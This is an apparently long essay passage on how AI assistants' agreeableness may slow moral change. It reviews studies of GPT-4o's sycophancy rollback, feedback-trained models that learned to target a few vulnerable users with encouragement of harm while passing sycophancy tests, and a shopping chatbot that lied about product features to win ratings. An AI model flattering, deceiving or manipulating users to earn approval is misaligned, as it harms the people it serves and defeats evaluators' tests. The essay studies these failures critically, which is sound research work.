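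But the approval scores depend on what users already believe. Most are glad of the challenge because they think employers should look after their staff, and the reply reminded them of it. In a society where hardly anyone thought this applied to cleaners, most users might still find the question impertinent a month later. The reassuring reply might then get 75% approval and the challenging one 30%, and an assistant that served people's considered wishes would help keep cleaners unpaid when they were ill. John Newton, the slave-ship captain, would probably still have been grateful a month later if an assistant had told him his trade was respectable.

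The reply can also change the person who judges it. If the grievance reply convinces the man that cleaners are cheats, he may approve of it more after a month than he did at first. Training on later approval could therefore reward a model for changing people's views so that they approve of its replies.

### A feed that follows what people say they want

Social media companies have ranked posts by predicted engagement for years, so their feeds let us compare what people use with what they say they want. In early 2023 Twitter's algorithm predicted ten kinds of engagement, such as whether someone would reply to a tweet or linger on it for two minutes. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, audited the algorithm with 806 American users that February. They collected the first ten tweets the algorithm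 would have shown each person and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants saw both sets mixed in random order and said whether they wanted to see tweets like each one.

People rated the algorithm's choices slightly higher than the recent tweets overall (by 0.06 standard deviations), but they rated its political choices lower than the recent political tweets (by 0.18 standard deviations). The political tweets it chose were much angrier (by 0.75 standard deviations), and its choices overall expressed more hostility towards the reader's political opponents. Twitter's own experiments had found that the algorithm made people spend more time on the site. The engagement diagnosis would predict this combination of more use and political tweets that people say they like less.

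Milli and colleagues then built a feed from the ten tweets, out of about twenty, that each person said they most wanted to see. This feed was less angry, less partisan and less hostile than the algorithm's. But nearly all the fall in partisanship came from dropping tweets from the other political side, and nearly all the fall in hostility came from dropping attacks on the reader's own side. Hostility towards the other side stayed about the same, so a Democrat would have seen fewer Republican attacks on Democrats but about as many Democratic attacks on Republicans as before.

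This supports the view that preference satisfaction would cause the freeze, because showing people the tweets they said they wanted removed much of the criticism of their own side. But the analysis was exploratory and the pool of tweets was small. The algorithm had picked about half of them, so the pool may have included few polite tweets from the other side. When the researchers broke ties between equally wanted tweets in favour of the less hostile one, hostility fell a great deal and people did not see more from their own side. They also cite a study of Facebook in which ranking by stated preference reduced the share of posts from people of the reader's own race or religion. People may therefore want political agreement more deliberately than they want the company of people like them in other ways.

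A feed that people like less may also leave their attitudes unchanged. Milli and colleagues cite an experiment on Facebook and Instagram's ranking algorithms that found no significant effect on hostility between political camps over up to three months.

### What happened with GPT-4o

The best-documented case of an assistant becoming too agreeable is OpenAI's update to GPT-4o in spring 2025. VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) describes widespread reports that the model had flattered users and even supported delusions and destructive ideas. OpenAI released the update on 24 and 25 April. By Sunday it could see that the model was misbehaving, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

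In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published on 29 April, OpenAI admitted that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. It published a more detailed explanation on 2 May. The update had combined changes to user feedback, memory and the freshness of the training data, each of which had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also thinks a new signal, based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, probably amplified the shift because users sometimes favour agreeable answers. Its release process included no test for sycophancy, although staff had been discussing the risk for some time.

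This was a company's early assessment of its own mistake, and it does not establish how much each change contributed. If it is roughly right, the episode fits the engagement diagnosis only loosely. A thumbs-up records what someone liked a moment ago, so it is closer to the immediate ratings in the cleaner example than to the return visits. OpenAI's tests on small groups of users did include usage patterns, which may have influenced the decision to release the update, but the company mainly blames the ratings. To explain the episode, the engagement diagnosis would have to cover any quick sign of satisfaction, as well as use.

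With that change, the episode supports it quite well. Users in the tests liked the new model, but within days of the full release many people complained about it. The complaints may have come from different people, so they do not prove that anyone changed their mind. OpenAI promised to "heavily weight long-term user satisfaction", which assumes that people eventually tire of flattery. It also promised to let users choose among several default personalities, which would help only if they did not choose the flattering one.

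### Training models on users' verdicts

Experiments can show more directly what happens when developers train a model on users' reactions. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues repeatedly trained a small open model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on simulated users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In one setting, users asked political questions that hinted at their own opinions. The model was already fairly sycophantic, and after training it agreed strongly with even the most extreme views.

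In another setting, simulated users told a therapy chatbot that they wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs. Only some of them would reward the chatbot for encouraging it. Even when these were just 2% of users, the model learned to recognise them from their background and encouraged them, while still giving everyone else sensible advice. Standard tests for sycophancy often showed no increase. The researchers wrote the users' reactions so that a model could exploit them, so the experiment shows what such training can do but doesn't measure how often real products behave this way. It does suggest that an assistant could be balanced on average and still confirm the views of the people who most want confirmation.

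The reward in these experiments was satisfaction, not time spent, so chasing use is not necessary for the problem to arise. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, tested whether it would help to ask people later. They define how well a conversation served someone by what happens afterwards:

U = Σ γ^t · r(s_t, a_t; θ)

Here s_t is the person's situation at time t after the conversation, a_t is what they do, and θ stands for their preferences. The function r gives the value of that situation and action to someone with those preferences, and γ is a number up to 1 that can make later moments count for less. People who rate a conversation as soon as it ends can only guess at U, and the assistant can influence their guess.

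In the main experiment, simulated shoppers asked a chatbot about products whose features only the chatbot could see. A shopper scored 0 for buying nothing and −1 for buying something that lacked a feature they needed. Otherwise, the score was the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price they paid. Someone who paid $1,000 for a suitable television when another cost $800 would score 0.8.

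When Liang and colleagues trained the chatbot on immediate ratings, satisfaction rose steadily while the average score fell below zero. In one example, the chatbot told a shopper who needed an 8K television that two of the options were 8K, when none were. When the simulated shoppers gave their ratings after finding out what they had bought, both satisfaction and the score rose. In a study with real users, the chatbot trained this way also served them better and satisfied them more. This is the strongest evidence for the engagement diagnosis, because ratings from the same kind of user produced either a misleading assistant or an honest one, depending on when the researchers asked for them.

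The formula keeps θ fixed, which is reasonable when someone is shopping for a television. But the θ of the cleaner's employer includes his views on what employers owe their staff, so a change in those views would be a change in θ. An assistant trained perfectly on this formula would be rewarded for raising a new consideration only insofar as it served the values he started with.

The other difference is how people find out they were wrong. The shopper discovers the mistake by switching on the television, whose resolution doesn't depend on what the chatbot said. The employer may discover his only if the cleaner or somebody else tells him. If the assistant's reassurance stops him from raising the subject with her again, a month's delay will not help.

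Evidence from real conversations with Claude, Anthropic's assistant, supports the same conclusion. *Who's in Charge?* analysed more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. Users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations that might lead them to form false beliefs, hand over their moral judgements, or let the AI make personal decisions for them. When there were signs that a user had adopted the AI's value judgement or acted on its script, the thumbs-up rate was well below average. Some of these users regretted what they had done, and some wrote "It wasn't me" about messages that the AI had drafted.

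That contrast is partly a result of the method, because the researchers identified these cases partly by users' expressions of regret. But users who appeared to have adopted a false belief still gave a thumbs-up more often than average, presumably because they did not know it was false. Asking for people's approval later can correct only the mistakes they notice. If an assistant quietly confirms someone's moral attitude, that person may never have a reason to regret it.

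The same researchers tested a reward model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. For each of 360 prompts written to invite this sort of overreach, they had it pick the best of up to 32 answers. The answers it picked were about as likely to overreach as answers picked without it. So the reward model did not favour overreaching answers the way users seem to, but it did not select against them either.

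### Which assistant people prefer

Four sets of experiments asked people directly which kind of assistant they liked, and the results at first seem to conflict.

| Study | Versions compared | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Cheng and colleagues | Agreeing and critical | People rated agreeing replies 9–15% higher in quality and were 13% more likely to say they would return |
| Ibrahim and colleagues | Agreeing, neutral and challenging | 54.6% of 500 people chose the agreeing one |
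| Conlon and Schwardmann | Ordinary and more sycophantic | People found the more sycophantic one slightly less useful and less enjoyable |
| *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* | Objective, ordinary, mildly sycophantic and strongly sycophantic | People rated the objective one least respectful and least satisfying, and the other three about equally |

The results are compatible if people's approval rises steeply as an assistant goes from critical to fairly agreeable, and then levels off. Cheng and colleagues would then have compared two points on the steep part, as would Ibrahim and colleagues. In the Ibrahim study, participants had a short conversation about a personal problem with each of three unlabelled assistants, then picked the one they would most like to continue with. If they had chosen at random, about a third would have picked the agreeing one.

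Conlon and Schwardmann's ordinary chatbot already favoured the user's side, so making it more sycophantic had little effect on how much people liked it. Ratings of usefulness fell by 0.07 points and of enjoyment by 0.03 points on a five-point scale. The share of people who wanted the same chatbot again fell by 1.5 percentage points, from roughly 65%, though this last drop could be due to chance. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that existing assistants may already be close to the level of validation that people like best.

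In the November 2026 study of accuracy and approval, 200 people discussed a four-day working week, a ban on single-use plastics and content moderation on social media with one of four versions of the same model: an objective one, an ordinary one and two sycophantic ones. The objective version was instructed to judge claims on their merits and be respectful. On a five-point scale, its users rated it 3.76 on average for satisfaction and 3.73 for trust, compared with 4.41 and 4.26 for the ordinary version. Neither sycophantic version scored significantly higher than the ordinary one. But in a separate test, in which a simulated user kept pressing the model to accept a wrong answer, the objective version ended with the right answer 82% of the time, the ordinary one 60% and the strongly sycophantic one 9%.

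The objective version also lowered people's confidence in their opinion more often, in 13.9% of discussions compared with 3.6% for the ordinary version, although this difference was only marginally significant after the researchers corrected for multiple tests. A drop in confidence is often the first sign that someone is reconsidering a view, so the assistant people liked least also seemed the most likely to make them reconsider.

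Subject matter probably also explains some of the disagreement. Many of the decisions in Conlon and Schwardmann's study involved money or had a correct answer, so participants had a reason to want good information. They were also less likely to want a chatbot's help with moral decisions than with other decisions. Ibrahim and colleagues' participants brought personal problems, and those who chose the agreeing assistant mostly did so because they felt it understood them best and was easy to talk to. They were no more likely than the others to say it gave the most useful advice.

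A company that gave people what they preferred would therefore have little reason to make its assistant more flattering than today's, and some reason not to make it more critical. Conlon and Schwardmann found no clear rise in sycophancy among the models companies have released since 2024, although all 54 of the other models they tested favoured the user's side. This is some reassurance that flattery will not keep increasing, but it gives little hope that competition will produce assistants that challenge people.

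These results give the preference diagnosis some support, because people chose agreement even when nobody was trying to increase their use of a product. But they may have wanted warmth rather than agreement. The objective version differed from the others in both tone and how much it agreed, so the study cannot show which difference mattered. The preference was also not universal, since 45.4% of Ibrahim and colleagues' participants chose the neutral or the challenging assistant.

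The preference did not obviously weaken over time. In the three-week trial by Ibrahim and colleagues, people with the agreeing assistant consistently rated their conversations as more helpful than people with the neutral or challenging one did, and they felt increasingly understood. But they gave these ratings right after each conversation, and none of the four studies asked people weeks later whether they were glad of a particular reply.

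### How well each diagnosis is supported

There is fairly strong evidence that quick signals of satisfaction can favour replies that serve people badly by their own standards, including the shopping experiments, the GPT-4o episode and the regrets of some Claude users. The evidence that use in particular is to blame is weaker, and comes mainly from Twitter's political tweets and from what Cheng's participants said about coming back.

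The engagement diagnosis also implies that an assistant serving people's reflective wishes would not impede moral change. This is almost untested, and the closest experiment involved televisions. The philosophical case for it is that people's considered wishes often include hearing objections, and that those wishes are still developing. That may well be true of quarrels, but people are less likely to wish for objections they cannot foresee. The employer might sincerely want honest criticism of how he treats his friends and never think to ask about how he treats his cleaner.

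The preference diagnosis rests mostly on the argument that moral change alters the preferences an assistant would be serving. The feed that people said they wanted and people's choice of agreeable assistants both fit this diagnosis, but they recorded quick reactions, so neither shows what would happen if an assistant perfectly served people's considered wishes. On present evidence, the engagement diagnosis better explains why assistants flatter people now, provided it is widened to include quick ratings. The preference diagnosis gives good reason to doubt that asking people later would be enough to protect moral change.

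A company could run a fairly simple test by going back to users a month after they asked a moral question. It would show them the reply they received beside one that set out the other person's case, and ask which they would rather have had. Showing both replies would reduce the risk that people simply approve of whatever persuaded them. If most users preferred the fuller reply, their considered wishes would favour moral friction, as the engagement diagnosis requires. If they still preferred reassurance, better measurement would not solve the problem. The company should report the results separately for questions on which most people agree and questions on which only a minority objects to common practice, because the two diagnoses differ most on the second kind.

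To test the effect on attitudes, researchers would have to randomly assign people to three groups for perhaps a year. The first group would use an assistant trained to increase return visits, the second would use one trained on users' approval a month later, and the third would use none. Halfway through, everyone would hear an unfamiliar moral argument from a person, such as the case for giving cleaners sick pay. If training for engagement causes the freeze, the second group should change their minds about as often as the third, and the first group should do so less often. If satisfying preferences causes it, both groups with assistants should change their minds less often than the third.

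Such a trial would have to be large, because few adults change their moral views in a year. If 5% of people without an assistant changed their minds and 4% of those with one did, researchers would need about 6,700 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. That is far more people than any of the experiments on agreeable assistants had, but a very small number for a company whose product has hundreds of millions of users.

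## Designs meant to keep dissent alive, and how they have fared

A year-long trial would help show which kind of training slows moral change, but designers have already tried several ways to keep dissent alive. Some have built assistants that argue with their users or support outnumbered members of a group. Others have tried to change what models learn in training, or who writes the rules that models follow.

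### Assistants that challenge the user

The simplest remedy is an assistant that challenges its users, and Ibrahim and colleagues tested one in their three-week trial. Before each conversation, they inserted a hidden exchange in which a user asked the model to point out contradictions and flaws in the user's reasoning. The challenging, neutral and agreeing versions had the same instructions about tone and style, so the challenging one was not meant to be ruder.

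People still liked the challenging assistant less than the agreeing one. They felt less understood, were in a less positive mood after the conversations and were less inclined to act on the advice. They were also less certain of their views, as the designer of such an assistant would hope. About 84% of people with an assistant completed all 12 conversations, and the dropout rate did not differ significantly between versions. But the researchers paid a bonus for finishing, so people might not keep using a challenging assistant at home. The trial's main analyses compared the other groups with the agreeing one, so they do not show whether challenge achieved more than a neutral conversation.

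If an assistant objects to everything, users also can't infer anything about a plan from the fact that it objected. Suppose half of the plans people bring for advice are unwise. If a friend objects to 80% of unwise plans and 20% of sensible ones, her objection raises the chance that a plan is unwise from 50% to 80%. An objection from the assistant leaves the chance at 50%. Its arguments may still be good, but regular users would probably learn to discount the fact that it objected.

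A designer could instead have the assistant set out several views without taking a side, as the trial's neutral version did. Because models lean towards agreement, Ibrahim and colleagues had to run each reply through a model again to remove validating phrases, which adds computation to every answer. They also found that the agreeing assistant's advice was more self-focused and less considerate of others than the other versions' advice. A neutral assistant may therefore be enough to bring the other person's interests into the conversation.

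Cai, Arawjo and Glassman (2024), in *Antagonistic AI*, go much further. They consider assistants that are confrontational, interrupt people or are rude, and suggest that these could make users confront their assumptions, build resilience and develop healthier boundaries in relationships. Their ideas came partly from a workshop in which participants designed fictional products, and they have no evidence that such assistants work. They say a responsible designer must get the user's consent, the context and the framing of the antagonism right.

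Requiring users' consent resolves much of the ethical worry but limits whom the remedy reaches. The man who refused to pay his injured cleaner is unlikely to switch on a setting that makes his assistant argue with him. The canvassers in Miami changed attitudes partly because they knocked on the doors of people who had not asked for a conversation.

### Speaking up for the outnumbered

An assistant can also bring dissent into a group. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making*, put 96 Koreans into 24 online groups, each with three "seniors" and one "junior". The groups had to choose a new team leader and a contractor. The researchers gave the seniors reasons to prefer a safe candidate and the junior reasons to prefer a bold one. They told the junior that the seniors' evaluations would affect the junior's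 pay, although they paid everyone the same amount.

Each group did one task without AI. For the other task, half the groups had an AI that questioned the emerging consensus after every eight messages. The other half had the same AI, but the junior could also send it private messages, which it reworded and posted as its own. The seniors did not know about this, so they could not tell whether an objection came from the AI or the junior. The table shows the juniors' average answers on seven-point scales and how much they typed.

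| Juniors' experience | No AI | AI objects | AI objects and passes on the junior's messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Felt safe to speak | 4.25 | 4.08 | 3.17 |
| Felt marginalised | 3.46 | 2.92 | 4.42 |
| Satisfied with the process | 3.79 | 4.92 | 2.92 |
| Characters typed | 578 | 535 | 709 |

When the AI made its own objections, junior participants were more satisfied and felt less marginalised, and some participants described a more open atmosphere. When it also passed on the juniors' views, a feature meant to protect them, juniors wrote more but felt less safe. Several had expected their opinion to count for more if the AI voiced it, but the seniors ignored it. Juniors also had to follow the discussion while deciding what to tell the AI, then wait for its turn to speak.

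Neither version of the AI changed the outcome much. Across the experiment, about 80% of the groups' decisions matched what the seniors preferred. Only 12 juniors used each version, so the averages are imprecise, and the participants were defending opinions the researchers had given them. Someone who really believed a colleague was being treated unjustly might have argued harder.

### Why a machine's dissent carries less weight

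Seniors told Lee and colleagues that they had ignored the AI because it was an AI, or had given its words less weight because they did not come from a person. This fits Moscovici's theory, because dissent is easy to explain away when it comes from a machine whose job is to disagree. Unlike a junior, who risked the bonus by objecting, the AI had nothing to lose.

Seniors also noticed that the AI's position shifted with the group's consensus, because it argued against whatever the group currently favoured. It therefore seemed merely contrary, while people who defend the same view throughout a discussion seem to believe it.

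Another problem with passing on a person's dissent through a machine is that it hides who is dissenting. Readers of Olaudah Equiano's autobiography knew that he had been a slave, which gave his arguments an authority that an anonymous summary would have lacked. The junior's objection was also anonymous, so the junior could not build a reputation for being right. One junior wondered who would be responsible if the AI's words changed the decision.

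Machine dissent can still be useful. Dissent can persuade the majority, but it can also free people who already disagree to say so, and sincerity probably matters less for the second effect. Asch's students became more independent when a partner broke with the majority, even if the partner was also wrong. Similarly, a single dissenting AI on a panel made people less likely to follow the others. One senior in Lee's study thought the junior spoke more freely because at least the AI was on the junior's side.

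People do not always discount what a machine says, since the supposed AI that gave moral reasons in the Moscow experiment seemed to sway participants. Lee and colleagues did not test the same objection with and without an AI label, so they cannot show how much of the seniors' indifference came from the label rather than the quality of the AI's questions. They suggest requiring a group to respond to each objection before it decides, and letting dissenters see and edit any message that an AI rewords for them and choose when it is sent. The Habermas Machine avoids part of the problem because members know that its statements come from their own opinions.

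### Learning from nine centuries of moral change

Changing how an assistant talks does not change the values it learned in training. A year before the lock-in theorem, its lead researcher and colleagues proposed training models to imitate how moral attitudes change, so that the models would not simply absorb the attitudes of their own time (*ProgressGym*; Qiu, Zhang et al., 2024).

To do this they needed people from the past, so they built substitutes:

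1. They collected 38 gigabytes of text written between 1221 and 2022, including books, newspapers and legal documents.
2. For each of nine centuries, they took two sizes of Llama 3, a model from Meta, and trained them further on that century's texts.
3. They taught each model to follow instructions using about 3,000 questions and answers that contained no moral opinions or references to a period.
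4. They put 5,104 questions about morals and world views to each model and reduced its answers to a profile of 19 numbers, which included the weight it gave to loyalty and to not deceiving people.

An assistant then meets these simulated people one century at a time. The benchmark has three tasks. In Follow, the assistant learns from each century's answers and scores well if its profile resembles that century's. In Predict, it scores well if its profile resembles those of later centuries. In Coevolve, the simulated people also learn from the assistant. At each step the researchers train them on the next century's answers and then on the assistant's. The score depends on how close the people come to later centuries, so an assistant that held them back would score badly.

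Qiu and colleagues tested "lifelong" methods, which retrain the assistant on each century's preferences as they arrive, and "extrapolative" methods, which project the trend forward and train on the projected preferences. Suppose the researchers record a preference for one of two answers to a moral question as −1 and for the other as +1. If the preference was −1 in one century and +1 in the next, extending the trend in a straight line gives +3 for the century after. The extrapolative method treats this as a strong preference and includes that comparison three times in the training data.

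Extrapolative methods, which project the trend, did not clearly work better than lifelong methods, which follow it. In Predict, the task designed to reward foresight, the best extrapolative method beat the best lifelong one by 29.5 to 23.3 with reinforcement learning from human feedback, but lost by 31.3 to 31.7 with direct preference optimization, which trains on comparisons without a separate reward model. In Coevolve, the best extrapolative method scored 39.0 and the best lifelong one 38.6, and some extrapolative runs damaged the model so badly that it could no longer follow instructions. Qiu and colleagues call these results exploratory.

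The simulated people were the weakest part of the design. The thirteenth-century and modern models had very similar moral concerns, which may reflect real stability or may mean that the old texts barely changed the model. When researchers asked the thirteenth-century model about God and the King, its answer partly explained what people believe "in many monarchies", much as a modern textbook would. Over 99% of the documents were in English. Legal documents supplied about two-thirds of the text by the paper's figures, so the models learned more from judges and lawmakers than from the people who petitioned them.

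Later researchers have built cleaner models of the past by training them without modern text. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) describes TypewriterLM, a model with 7.24 billion parameters trained only on text up to 1913. Events after that date were less predictable to it than earlier ones, whereas events from every period were about equally predictable to a modern Llama model. *Time Machine Experiments* (2026) describes a larger model, Talkie, trained on 260 billion tokens (words or parts of words) of English text published before 1930. The paper also notes that telling a modern model to act as if it were in an earlier period does not reliably remove its knowledge of later events.

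Such models could provide a fairer test of moral forecasting, since a model with no data from after 1913 must predict the attitudes of 1960 without having seen them. But they would not solve the problem that the texts record some people's attitudes and not others'. *Chronologic* (2026) questions whether modelling old texts reproduces the minds of those who wrote them. It adds that the written record is a biased sample of past behaviour, and that compressing it into a model may make people seem more alike than they were.

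### Whether a forecast is less arbitrary than the present

Even an accurate model of the past would not explain why anyone should train an assistant on a projection of future values. One argument for doing so is that staying with today's values is also a choice, and not an obviously safe one. Every earlier century accepted things that later ones condemned, so ours probably does too. An imperfect forecast could still be better than assuming that moral change has just ended.

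The same history supports many forecasts. Suppose people accepted slavery in the eighteenth century (−1) and condemned it in the nineteenth and twentieth (+1 and +1). A straight line through the last two points predicts +1 from then on, but a curve through all three predicts −5 two centuries later, meaning strong approval of slavery. *ProgressGym* describes its second-order method in a theorem as fitting such a curve, though its verbal definition differs by one order and would produce the straight line. Somebody has to choose the forecasting rule, and people will tend to prefer the one whose forecast they like.

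People's answers sometimes vary for reasons other than moral change. In *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025), Keswani, Cousins and colleagues asked 404 people, in several sessions over up to two weeks, which of two patients should receive a kidney. When a case was repeated, people departed from their usual answer about 6–20% of the time, more often when the choice was hard. Some seemed to simplify their reasoning over the sessions, and others changed their answers roughly at random. A method that projects trends from such answers could treat a lapse of attention as the start of moral change.

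Keswani and colleagues ask whether an AI should follow a person's earlier preference, the later one, both or neither. The philosopher Richard Pettigrew, whom Tomašev and colleagues cite, proposes that people whose values change should weigh the values of their past, present and expected future selves. This gives expected future values limited influence, but somebody must still choose the weights and guess what the future self will value.

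*ProgressGym* describes itself as neutral about values and avoids saying which moral changes are good. But its main scores reward resemblance to later centuries, so in practice it treats later as better. To justify this, a moral realist would need a reason to think that history moves towards the truth, and an anti-realist would need a reason for people today to care what their great-grandchildren will want. The trend itself provides neither reason. If most people were going to become indifferent to animal suffering, that would not be a reason to become indifferent sooner.

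A forecast can also be self-fulfilling. If millions of people use an assistant that already holds the predicted views, their own views may move towards the prediction, and the next round of data will appear to confirm it. Qiu and colleagues argue that extrapolation reduces the assistant's influence because it aims at the values people would have had without the assistant, but after the first round the data already reflect that influence.

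The method is a poor substitute for moral entrepreneurs. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that it can extend existing trends but cannot easily introduce a new moral idea, and that new ideas seem to have driven much of moral progress. In the texts of 1700, nobody could have found a trend towards abolition strong enough to project. Qiu and colleagues suggest also using AI to help with moral philosophy. It seems more defensible to use a forecast to raise questions with users ("people have been extending concern to more kinds of animal; should that include fish?") than to train it into an assistant as answers, because users can reject what a question suggests.

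### Training for a range of views

Another approach deals only with present disagreements and tries to keep training from erasing them. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes three goals that researchers pursue with this approach. Suppose 60% of people would blame the Christmas poster and 40% would not.

- **Overton pluralism** means giving every user the range of views that people support, so each person who asked about the quarrel would hear the case on both sides. The name comes from the "Overton window", the range of opinions that a society finds acceptable at a given time.
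- **Steerable pluralism** means answering faithfully from a perspective that the user names, such as a grieving sister-in-law's.
- **Distributional pluralism** means matching how often people give each answer, so the assistant would blame the poster in about 60% of conversations.

The survey expresses the distributional goal as

P_M(y | x, g) ≈ P_H(y | x, g)

where x is the question, y is an answer and g is the group of people whose views serve as the standard. P_M is how often the model gives that answer, and P_H is how often people in the group do. Someone has to choose the group, and researchers can only estimate its opinions from a sample.

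Distributional training and Overton pluralism would affect dissent differently. Ordinary training on ratings can make a model give one answer almost every time, even when raters only mildly prefer it. Distributional training would prevent that, but each user would still hear only one verdict, and a view held by 2% of people would reach 2% of users. Under Overton pluralism, every user would hear more than one view.

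*Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) uses reinforcement learning to reward answers that present several defensible perspectives instead of merging them into one. The paper reports that this makes models more pluralistic and can be scaled up efficiently. Such training addresses the narrow range of verdicts and reasons that audits of moral advice have found.

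Training of this kind is limited by the Overton window, defined as the range of views that are socially acceptable or viable at a specific time. In 1700, that range had little room for the abolition of slavery. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* describes the standard slightly differently, as a set of views whose relevance or defensibility people have confirmed, which leaves more room for an unpopular view with good arguments. Under either definition, the training protects existing disagreements better than new ones.

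Steerable models could expose users to new ideas, because a curious user could ask how a committed vegan would see a question. But users could also steer a model to give only views like their own. According to the survey, a model that changes its answers when someone names a group does not necessarily represent that group faithfully, so a request for a vegan's view might produce a caricature that is easy to dismiss.

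A model could also be fair to different views over time without including all of them in each answer. According to *AI Alignment through a Game-theoretic Lens* (2026), Klassen and colleagues proposed judging how well a system serves different parties over a whole sequence of actions. An assistant giving moral advice might then support someone through four quarrels and present the other person's side in the fifth. The user would hear criticism less often than from an assistant that gave both sides every time, but would probably have come to trust the assistant by then.

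### Written rules and who writes them

Companies also write rules for how their models should behave. Under OpenAI's published rules in February 2025, its models were not supposed to flatter users or agree with them all the time. Two months later it released the flattering version of GPT-4o, with no test for sycophancy in the release process. Written rules therefore need tests to check that models follow them. Under the constitution that Anthropic published for Claude in January 2026, the model should also avoid flattery, offer balanced perspectives and encourage people to think for themselves. Rules like these address sycophancy directly but do less about homogenization, since somebody still has to decide which perspectives a balanced answer includes.

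Anthropic trains its models partly through Constitutional AI, in which a model compares possible answers according to written principles and those comparisons serve as the training signal. Caputo (2026) notes in *Alignment as Jurisprudence* that the first constitution drew on sources as different as the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and Apple's terms of service. The public can see and debate written principles more easily than the values implicit in raters' choices, but a company still chose the principles.

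In *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) tried letting the public write an AI model's constitution. They invited 1,002 American adults, chosen to match the population by age, gender, income and region, to propose principles and vote on one another's proposals. Participants submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The researchers removed duplicates and unsuitable statements, leaving 275. A clustering program sorted participants into two groups by how they voted, one nearly twice the size of the other.

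Caputo criticises the result as a kind of majority rule, because principles that most participants chose would govern the model even for people who rejected them. The selection method was more protective than that. Huang and colleagues gave each statement a score:

score = (share of group A that agrees) × (share of group B that agrees)

Suppose 95% of the larger group and 40% of the smaller one agree with a statement. About three-quarters of all participants support it, but it scores 0.38. A statement that 86% of each group supports scores 0.74. The effective cut-off was 0.723, so a statement needed the agreement of at least 72% of each group to get in, and a bare majority could not impose its view on the smaller group.

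The method lets a large minority block a statement, but no minority can get its own view adopted. If one person in twenty in each group thought an assistant should point out the suffering behind cheap meat, a statement saying so would score 0.0025. If British people had drawn up a constitution this way in 1780, it would almost certainly have contained nothing against the slave trade. Broad agreement is a good test of which rules people will accept now, but a poor way to find rules that a later majority will wish had been adopted.

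The model trained on the public constitution showed less bias across nine social categories than one trained on Anthropic's, and did equally well on tests of language and mathematics. Caputo reports that the two constitutions overlapped by about half and that the public one put more emphasis on objectivity and impartiality. The public may therefore want more balance from an assistant than people's ratings of individual answers suggest. But Huang and colleagues had screened out people unfamiliar with generative AI, and all the participants were American.

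Caputo mentions juries as one way to give dissenters more weight. A system might consult a panel with a chosen mix of members instead of averaging everyone's views. He also raises the possibility that people should set the values of their own assistants, since a public morality may be out of place in a private conversation. That would protect a dissenter from the majority's rules, but it would also leave everyone else less exposed to the dissenter's views, and so could entrench the views people already hold.

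*Public Constitutional AI* (2024) addresses legitimacy more directly by proposing that ordinary people help write the constitution through public hearings, citizens' assemblies and online consultations. Public "AI courts" would then apply its principles to concrete cases, which developers would use in training. The courts may matter most for moral change, because reformers could keep bringing cases to argue that developers had applied a principle wrongly. But the courts would be slow and expensive, and a government could use them to control what assistants tell people about politics.

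### Paternalism, false balance and agreeable rivals

All these measures give people something they did not ask for, so they can be criticised as paternalistic. A man who asks whether he was right to refuse to pay his cleaner may feel entitled to an answer without a lecture. But an assistant that agrees with him has also chosen what to mention and what to leave out, so it cannot avoid influence altogether. Enríquez and colleagues reasonably propose that AI in public debate should inform people's choices, but should not push them towards particular conclusions or limit their options without their knowledge. By this standard, the assistant may mention that two weeks without pay could leave the cleaner short of rent, and should then help the man whatever he decides.

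A woman whose husband constantly blames her should not have to defend herself to her assistant too. An assistant hears only one side and cannot always recognise such a case, so asking what happened, or how the other person saw it, is safer than arguing by default. A question also does the user less harm if the assistant has misjudged the situation.

False balance is a harder objection, because an assistant that gives two sides equal time misleads people when the evidence clearly favours one. Equal time would also help extreme groups as much as reformers. In the tipping-point calculation, it made any norm easier to overturn, including a good one.

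An assistant can avoid some of this by separating facts from values. It can explain why people disagree about fishing without pretending that scientists are divided about whether fish can feel pain. On the moral question, it could give the strongest reasons on each side and leave the user to weigh them. Reporting how many people hold each view would also prevent false balance, but Chen and colleagues found that such figures unsettle people in the minority far more than people in the majority. Giving reasons first, and numbers only on request, would put less pressure on dissenters but would sometimes make a fringe view look more popular than it is.

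The commercial objection to assistants that disagree is that users will leave for a more agreeable rival, since most people chose the agreeing assistant when they could compare. Ibrahim and colleagues conclude that offering people a choice of styles is unlikely to be enough and that companies will have to change the models themselves. A company that did so alone would risk losing users. A law that bound every company would remove that risk, but if it also specified which objections to raise, all the assistants would raise the same ones.

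A narrower rule would avoid that. It could require an assistant that judges a quarrel to mention how the other person might see it, while leaving each company to decide what its models say. Users might not mind this as much as companies fear. The assistants that people disliked in these experiments were often both less warm and less agreeable, and people seem more willing to listen to criticism when it is gently worded. Companies could test this cheaply by giving a random group of users a version that is as warm as the current one but always includes the other person's side, then counting how many leave.
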